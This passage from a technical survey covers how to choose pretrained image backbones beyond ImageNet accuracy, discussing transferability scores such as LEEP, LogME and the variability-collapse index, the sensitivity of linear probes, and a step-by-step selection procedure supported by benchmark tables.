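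Abnar and colleagues had seen something similar with labelled pretraining. The last layer of their JFT networks gave the best features for ImageNet, but layer 5 or 6 did better for images of colorectal tissue. The final layers seem to act partly like a projection head, adapting general features to the pretraining task, but unlike a projection head, they stay in the network unless someone removes them.

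Bolya and colleagues also tested how changes to the training recipe affected a smaller version of the network. Doubling the batch size raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points, and a new optimiser with a higher learning rate raised it by 0.4. Neither change improved the network's best layer for object detection, but others did, including stronger augmentation and training on small images before larger ones. Together, the changes improved the best layer by almost 10 points, while the last layer stopped improving after the first.

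Network size had a similar effect. With the improved recipe, detection kept improving as the network grew to 2 billion weights when using features from the best layer, but not from the last, so testing only the last layer would hide the benefit of a larger network.

These features are useful only if people can access them. Bolya and colleagues removed the last three layers and trained the rest further together with a language model. Afterwards, the new last layer was the best for all the language tasks they tested. It also improved at locating objects from a description, although the additional training data did not cover that task.

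Spatial information also matters for systems that answer questions about pictures. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) compares backbones inside such systems and finds that ImageNet accuracy does not reliably predict how well they perform. For example, the largest version of MaxViT has higher ImageNet accuracy than the smaller ones but is much worse at locating objects. Some networks classify other datasets well and still perform badly inside these systems. The paper therefore suggests that large supervised networks overfit to classification in general, keeping the information that identifies the main object but losing most of the information about where things are.

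### The same pictures with different objectives

Networks like Perception Encoder and DINOv3 differ in both training objective and training data, so comparing them can't separate their effects. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six networks pretrained on the same ImageNet pictures and four pretrained on larger collections in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*. They fine-tuned all the weights on 600 tasks from each of ten datasets. Each task had 2 to 15 classes and at most 10 training pictures per class.

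Luo and colleagues fine-tuned each network with a range of settings and averaged the resulting class scores, because there were too few pictures to choose the learning rate or the length of training reliably. The table gives accuracy on four of the datasets and the average over all ten.

| Network | Pretraining | Sketches (%) | Flowers (%) | Satellite (%) | Fungi (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
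| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, labels | 63.6 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 47.6 | 68.9 |
| MAE | ImageNet, filling in hidden patches | 72.3 | 92.1 | 88.1 | 62.1 | 77.4 |
| Swin-B | ImageNet, labels | 71.5 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 60.7 | 77.6 |
| EsViT | ImageNet, no labels | 69.7 | 93.6 | 87.8 | 62.9 | 77.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet, labels | 74.6 | 90.8 | 86.4 | 60.8 | 77.9 |
| iBOT | ImageNet, no labels | 69.7 | 93.6 | 89.1 | 60.8 | 78.0 |
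| BiT ResNet-101 | ImageNet-21K, labels | 68.2 | 99.6 | 87.0 | 67.9 | 79.5 |
| CLIP | 400 million captioned pictures | 80.4 | 96.9 | 88.5 | 54.8 | 82.7 |
| DINOv2, small | 142 million pictures, no labels | 75.1 | 99.6 | 87.0 | 69.9 | 82.8 |
| DINOv2, base | 142 million pictures, no labels | 79.8 | 99.9 | 87.7 | 74.9 | 85.3 |

Apart from ResNet-50, the networks pretrained on ImageNet are within 0.6 points of each other on average, even though some learned with labels, some without labels and some by filling in hidden patches. ResNet-50 is about nine points behind. Luo and colleagues attribute this to its older training recipe, but ResNet-50 is also much smaller than the others.

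The differences are larger on some individual datasets than on average. ConvNeXt-B, trained with labels, leads iBOT and EsViT by about five points on the sketches, which show ImageNet classes. On flowers, where ImageNet has few classes, iBOT and EsViT lead by almost three points. Labels seem to help most when the new task uses the same classes, as with tight clusters on pets. All these results are for fine-tuning, which also removed most of the differences between the nine ResNet-50 objectives. The frozen features of the networks compared here could therefore differ much more.

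The pretraining data makes a larger difference on average. Even the small DINOv2 network, with about 21 million weights, beats every network pretrained on ImageNet alone. But these networks differ in more than their data, because the small DINOv2 learned by imitating a larger network.

A larger training set doesn't help on every task. On satellite images, none of the four networks pretrained on more data beats iBOT. On fungi, CLIP does worse than all the ImageNet networks except ResNet-50. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the species names, which were rare in the text CLIP's text encoder was trained on. But when they fine-tuned only its image encoder, accuracy rose to 58.9%, still below the five newer ImageNet networks, so the names can't be the whole explanation.

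## What should be measured besides ImageNet accuracy when choosing a pretrained model?

Someone with a new set of labelled images can download hundreds of pretrained networks and has four main ways to compare them. They can look up ImageNet accuracy without running anything. A transferability score requires running the new images through each network once, then doing a short calculation. A linear probe requires the same pass, then fitting a classifier. Fine-tuning takes far more compute, because each network needs several training runs to find good settings.

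Hergenröther and Orvieto measured the memory and time needed to adapt VMamba-B, a network with 88 million weights, to the textures dataset. Fine-tuning used 72 GB of GPU memory and a linear probe used 11 GB. The difference in time was much smaller, at 49 seconds per pass through the training images for fine-tuning and 36 for the probe, presumably because the probe ran every image through the backbone on every pass. Storing the features after the first pass avoids this.

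### ImageNet accuracy on single tasks

The same study compared 11 networks by visual prompting (learning a change to the input pictures). The overall correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.60, but there were large differences between the eight tasks.

| Task | Range over 11 networks (%) | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 69.3–75.7 | 0.73 |
| Textures | 62.1–70.8 | 0.66 |
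| Pets | 88.1–92.0 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3–96.6 | 0.49 |
| Flowers | 89.6–94.2 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.9–84.4 | 0.31 |
| Traffic signs | 86.2–91.6 | −0.23 |
| Satellite images | 94.1–96.9 | −0.23 |

Swin-B has the highest ImageNet accuracy of the 11 networks (84.5%) but the worst result on traffic signs, while DeiT-B has one of the lowest accuracies (81.8%) and the best result. With 11 networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.60 to be statistically significant, and only those for food and textures clearly do. ImageNet accuracy was no help in choosing among these networks for traffic signs, but the negative correlations don't show that better classifiers do worse on that task, since the 95% confidence interval around −0.23 runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.4.

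### Scores that use the new labels

A transferability score estimates how well a network will do on a new task without training it. One of the simplest is LEEP (log expected empirical prediction; Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues, 2020). It uses the network's original classification layer, even though the old classes may have nothing to do with the new ones.

Write θ(x)_z for the probability that the network gives to old class z on picture x. LEEP first works out how often each new class y goes with each old class:

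P(y, z) = (1/n) · Σ θ(x_i)_z, summing over the pictures whose label is y

Dividing by the total for z gives P(y | z), the chance of new class y given old class z. The score is then the average log probability of the correct new labels:

LEEP = (1/n) · Σ_i log( Σ_z P(y_i | z) · θ(x_i)_z )

Suppose a network trained on two old classes is shown four new pictures, two of species A and two of species B. It gives the first old class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 for the pictures of A, and 0.2 for both pictures of B. Then P(A | first class) is 1.6/2.0, or 0.8, and P(A | second class) is 0.2. The correct species gets probabilities of 0.74, 0.62, 0.68 and 0.68, and LEEP is −0.39. A network that gave the same output for every picture would score log 0.5, or −0.69, and a perfect one would score 0.

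Nguyen and colleagues prove that LEEP can't exceed the average log probability reached by the best new last layer, provided the layers considered include LEEP's own predictor. A high score therefore guarantees that the frozen features can fit the new training labels, but they may also fit them when the score is low. For example, a network might give two types of sports car nearly the same ImageNet probabilities but different features.

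LEEP also can't score a network without a classification layer, such as one pretrained without labels. You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, get round this by using only the features. The best fit of a linear classifier would be a poor score, because almost any network allows a perfect one when pictures are few. LogME instead averages the fit over all possible weights w:

p(y | F) = ∫ p(w) · p(y | F, w) dw

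F is the table of features, and y is the list of labels, with 1 for pictures of one class and 0 for the rest. LogME assumes that the weights w are normally distributed around zero and that the labels have normally distributed errors around the predictions w · f. It chooses the variances of both distributions to maximise the evidence, which is the probability density of y given F, averaged over the possible weights. The LogME score is the logarithm of this maximum, divided by the number of pictures and averaged over the classes.

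An example with two pictures, labelled +1 and −1, shows what the averaging does. Network A has a single feature, which is 1 for the first picture and −1 for the second. Network B has two features, (1, 0) for the first picture and (0, 1) for the second. Both networks' features can fit the labels perfectly. With both variances held at 1, the log evidence per picture is −1.36 for A and −1.52 for B. B scores lower because its features could have fitted any labels equally well, so the perfect fit is weaker evidence that they suit these labels.

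### How well the scores rank networks

The usual test compares a score's ranking of networks with their ranking after fine-tuning, using Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A τ of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs of networks are in the right order. Most recent studies use a version of τ that gives more weight to the best networks.

Papers that introduce a new score tend to report that it beats earlier ones. Nguyen and colleagues report that, for transfer from ImageNet to CIFAR-100, LEEP's correlation with accuracy was up to 30% better than that of the best earlier score. Kaichao You and colleagues report that LogME beat LEEP by a large margin in tests on 22 networks and 17 vision and language tasks. *Occam's model* (2025) proposes two more scores and reports that they beat the existing ones on images from seven domains.

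The tests vary in how closely they resemble choosing a backbone. One of the main LEEP experiments keeps the network fixed and varies the task, using 200 random subsets of 2 to 100 CIFAR-100 classes. More classes lower both LEEP and accuracy, so part of any correlation in this experiment comes from the number of classes. Nguyen and colleagues also test choosing between networks for one task, which is the problem a practitioner has.

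*How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (2025) calls for moving beyond static leaderboards. One problem with a static ranking is that if the same networks come top on every dataset in a benchmark, a transferability score can do well by giving the same order every time. ImageNet accuracy already provides such an order. *Benchmarking Transferability* (2025) sets a harder test by varying the pretraining data, the pool of networks and the fine-tuning method.

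LogME is up to 3,000 times faster than fine-tuning every candidate, but it needs the same pass through the backbone as a linear probe. For one dataset of a few thousand pictures, fitting the probe adds little time, and the probe directly measures accuracy on held-out pictures. Scores such as LogME make more sense for searching hundreds of networks, or when there are too few labels to hold any out.

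### The variability-collapse index

Measures of clustering suggest another kind of score, since tight clusters of ImageNet classes often go with poor transfer. Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, propose the variability-collapse index:

VCI = 1 − trace(Σ_T† Σ_B) / rank(Σ_B)

Σ_B and † have the same meaning as in NC1, and Σ_T is the covariance of all the features. VCI is 0 when every picture's features equal its class average, and higher when the features within each class are more spread out. If the K class averages differ in K − 1 directions, the theorem in the paper implies that the lowest squared error of a linear classifier on the same pictures is VCI · (K − 1)/(2K).

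Because of this link, VCI ignores changes that a linear classifier could undo. In the earlier example, two classes have averages 4 apart, with standard deviations of 0.5 along the line between them and 2 across it. Σ_B is 4 along the line and 0 across it, and Σ_T is 4.25 along the line and 4 across it, so VCI is 1 − 4/4.25, or 0.06. The simpler ratio of within-class to between-class variance is (0.25 + 4)/4, or 1.06. Multiplying the feature across the line by ten raises that ratio to about 100 but leaves VCI at 0.06.

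Xu and Liu trained 11 versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and fitted linear probes on ten datasets. They changed the softmax temperature τ in six versions and added a penalty of strength λ on similarity between pictures of the same class in the other five. The table shows five of the 11 versions.

| Training | ImageNet (%) | Within-class / between-class variance | VCI | Cars probe (%) | Average log odds, 10 datasets |
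|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.1 | 75.4 | 2.8 | 0.796 | 64.7 | 1.45 |
| τ = 0.4 | 77.5 | 2.1 | 0.755 | 64.4 | 1.44 |
| τ = 1 | 77.9 | 1.6 | 0.720 | 60.1 | 1.38 |
| λ = 3.75 | 77.3 | 3.8 | 0.719 | 50.4 | 1.22 |
| λ = 10 | 77.7 | 10.0 | 0.665 | 43.6 | 1.01 |

The penalty spread out the pictures of each class, as intended, yet the frozen features got worse. The simple variance ratio wrongly predicts better transfer here, while VCI falls along with transfer accuracy. The added variation must have been mostly in directions that don't separate the ImageNet classes. Across all 11 networks, the published figures give a correlation with average log odds of 0.88 for VCI and −0.31 for ImageNet accuracy.

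VCI still misses a lot. The networks with τ = 1 and λ = 3.75 have almost the same VCI, but their probe accuracies on cars differ by nearly ten points. All 11 networks have the same architecture, so these results don't show whether VCI can compare a ResNet with a transformer. Xu and Liu calculate VCI from ImageNet's images and labels, so a network's VCI is the same for every new task.

### Why the same probe gives 81% or 92%

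Linear probes measure transfer more directly than ImageNet accuracy does, but their results depend heavily on the fitting procedure. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 92.4% in the comparison of nine training objectives and 91.9% in Xu and Liu's tests. Zhou and colleagues first got 81.4%, and Salman and colleagues got 81.3% from the best of their four standard networks.

The clearest explanation comes from the second set of probes by Zhou and colleagues. They credit their wider search over penalties with raising this result to 91.7%. They tried 45 values between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁵, and Xu and Liu had tried 97 over a similar range.

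Salman and colleagues trained the new layer for 150 passes with a fixed weight decay of 0.0005, varying only the learning rate, for which they tried two values. If the penalty is written as λ‖W‖² and added to the summed loss, this weight decay corresponds to a λ of about 12.5 on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and about 0.5 on the flowers dataset, which has 2,040. A single weight decay is unlikely to suit both datasets. The penalty is a likely cause of their low result, but this is not proven because they also used random crops and did not completely freeze the backbones.

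A fixed penalty can also change which network looks better, because networks with larger features need smaller weights and so are penalised less. Tuning the penalty for each network removes this advantage.

Visual prompting gives a more extreme example. With an older method of converting ImageNet classes into new ones, a VMamba network scored 38.9% on flowers and a vision transformer scored 83.1%. Hergenröther and Orvieto used a newer method that learns a full layer for the conversion, and VMamba scored 93.7% against the transformer's 90.7%.

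### Frozen and fine-tuned rankings

Even careful probes can't always predict how models will rank after fine-tuning. Hergenröther and Orvieto adapted six networks to the textures dataset using four methods. One method, LoRA, keeps the pretrained weights unchanged and adds to each weight matrix a small learned correction, which is the product of two much thinner matrices.

| Network | ImageNet (%) | Visual prompting (%) | Linear probe (%) | Fine-tuning (%) | LoRA (%) |
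|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 84.5 | 68.5 | 77.1 | 79.6 | 81.3 |
| MambaVision-B | 84.2 | 65.6 | 70.2 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84.1 | 70.8 | 70.9 | 73.2 | 76.6 |
| VMamba-B | 83.9 | 67.9 | 67.5 | 73.3 | 75.0 |
| DeiT-B | 81.8 | 66.5 | 68.6 | 73.0 | 74.7 |
| ViT-B | 81.1 | 62.1 | 71.4 | 75.3 | 77.0 |

Among the 15 possible pairs of the six networks, the linear probe ranks 12 in the same order as fine-tuning does, ImageNet accuracy ranks 10 the same way, and visual prompting ranks only 6. ViT-B has the lowest ImageNet accuracy and comes last with visual prompting, but it comes second with each of the other three methods. Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance, because each figure has a standard error of about one point with 1,880 test images.

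A transferability score gives one order for the six networks, but visual prompting and fine-tuning disagree about which network is better in nine of the 15 pairs. So no score could get more than 70% of the pairs right on average over the two methods. Even LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning disagree on four pairs, although You et al. argue that more elaborate fine-tuning methods generally leave the ranking unchanged.

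### Suites of many tasks

Another option is to look up a network's results on a standard set of tasks, such as the 19 in VTAB, the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark. Seven mostly use ordinary photographs, four use satellite or medical images, and eight are structured tasks such as counting objects or judging their distance. ImageNet doesn't directly test the skills in the last group, so a suite like this can reveal weaknesses that another set of web photographs would miss. Results on other practical datasets also help predict results on a new one.

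A network's average score on a benchmark suite depends on which tasks the suite includes. If one network scores five points higher than another on VTAB's seven photographic tasks, five points lower on the eight structured tasks and the same on the rest, its average is only 0.3 points lower. Someone who wants to classify photographs should still prefer it.

Real averages can hide differences this large. In the visual-prompting study, VMamba-B and Swin-B average 85.8% and 85.7% over eight tasks, but VMamba-B is 4.4 points better on traffic signs and Swin-B is 4.7 points better on CIFAR-100.

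Luo and colleagues criticise a popular set of 11 datasets. Many of the pictures come from modern cities and resemble parts of ImageNet, and recent methods average above 90% on five of the datasets with only a few training pictures per class. The cars dataset also contains many wrong labels. Small differences in the average score on such a suite are weak evidence of which model will do better on a new task.

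### A procedure for choosing

A reasonable first step is to shortlist perhaps five to ten backbones that differ in architecture, pretraining data and training objective. ImageNet accuracy can exclude the clearly weak ones, but a difference of a point or two is too small to justify dropping a network. Results on tasks that resemble the new one should count for more than an overall average. LogME can help cut a list of hundreds of candidates, though it is safer to keep a few networks that it ranks lower.

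The next step is to train a linear probe on every shortlisted network, using the same data split and a wide range of regularisation strengths. An earlier layer is worth probing too, because useful features are harder to recover from the last layer of some networks. If the backbone will stay frozen in use, the probe results are enough to choose a network. Otherwise, the best two or three should be fine-tuned with several learning rates each, along with any network that scored poorly on the probe but has a good record on similar tasks.

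The final accuracy should be measured on test images that played no part in these choices. At 90% accuracy, 500 validation images give a standard error of 1.3 points. If 20 equally good networks had independent errors of that size, the highest score would overstate that network's accuracy by about 2.5 points. Networks tend to make the same mistakes, so the overstatement is usually smaller.

The evidence for each of these steps is stronger than the evidence for the whole sequence. The figures on how often a probe predicts the ranking after fine-tuning come from six networks on one dataset.

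The procedure is weakest when labels are scarce. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a small DINOv2 on satellite images with one labelled picture per class, and accuracy ranged from under 50% to over 80% depending on which pictures they drew. The best settings also varied, and the best learning rate for the backbone differed by up to 25-fold over ten draws. Cross-validation, which holds out each part of the training set in turn, can't work with one picture per class, and it chose poor settings when there were a few more.

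Averaging predictions over several settings, as Luo and colleagues do in their benchmark, removes the need to find the best one. On the satellite images, nine single settings gave between 42.5% and 71.0%, and the averaged predictions gave 70.7%. But the result still depends on which labelled pictures are drawn. With so few labels, a fair comparison of backbones needs many random draws, which someone with only one labelled picture per class can't make. Labelling more pictures may then be more useful than testing more networks.
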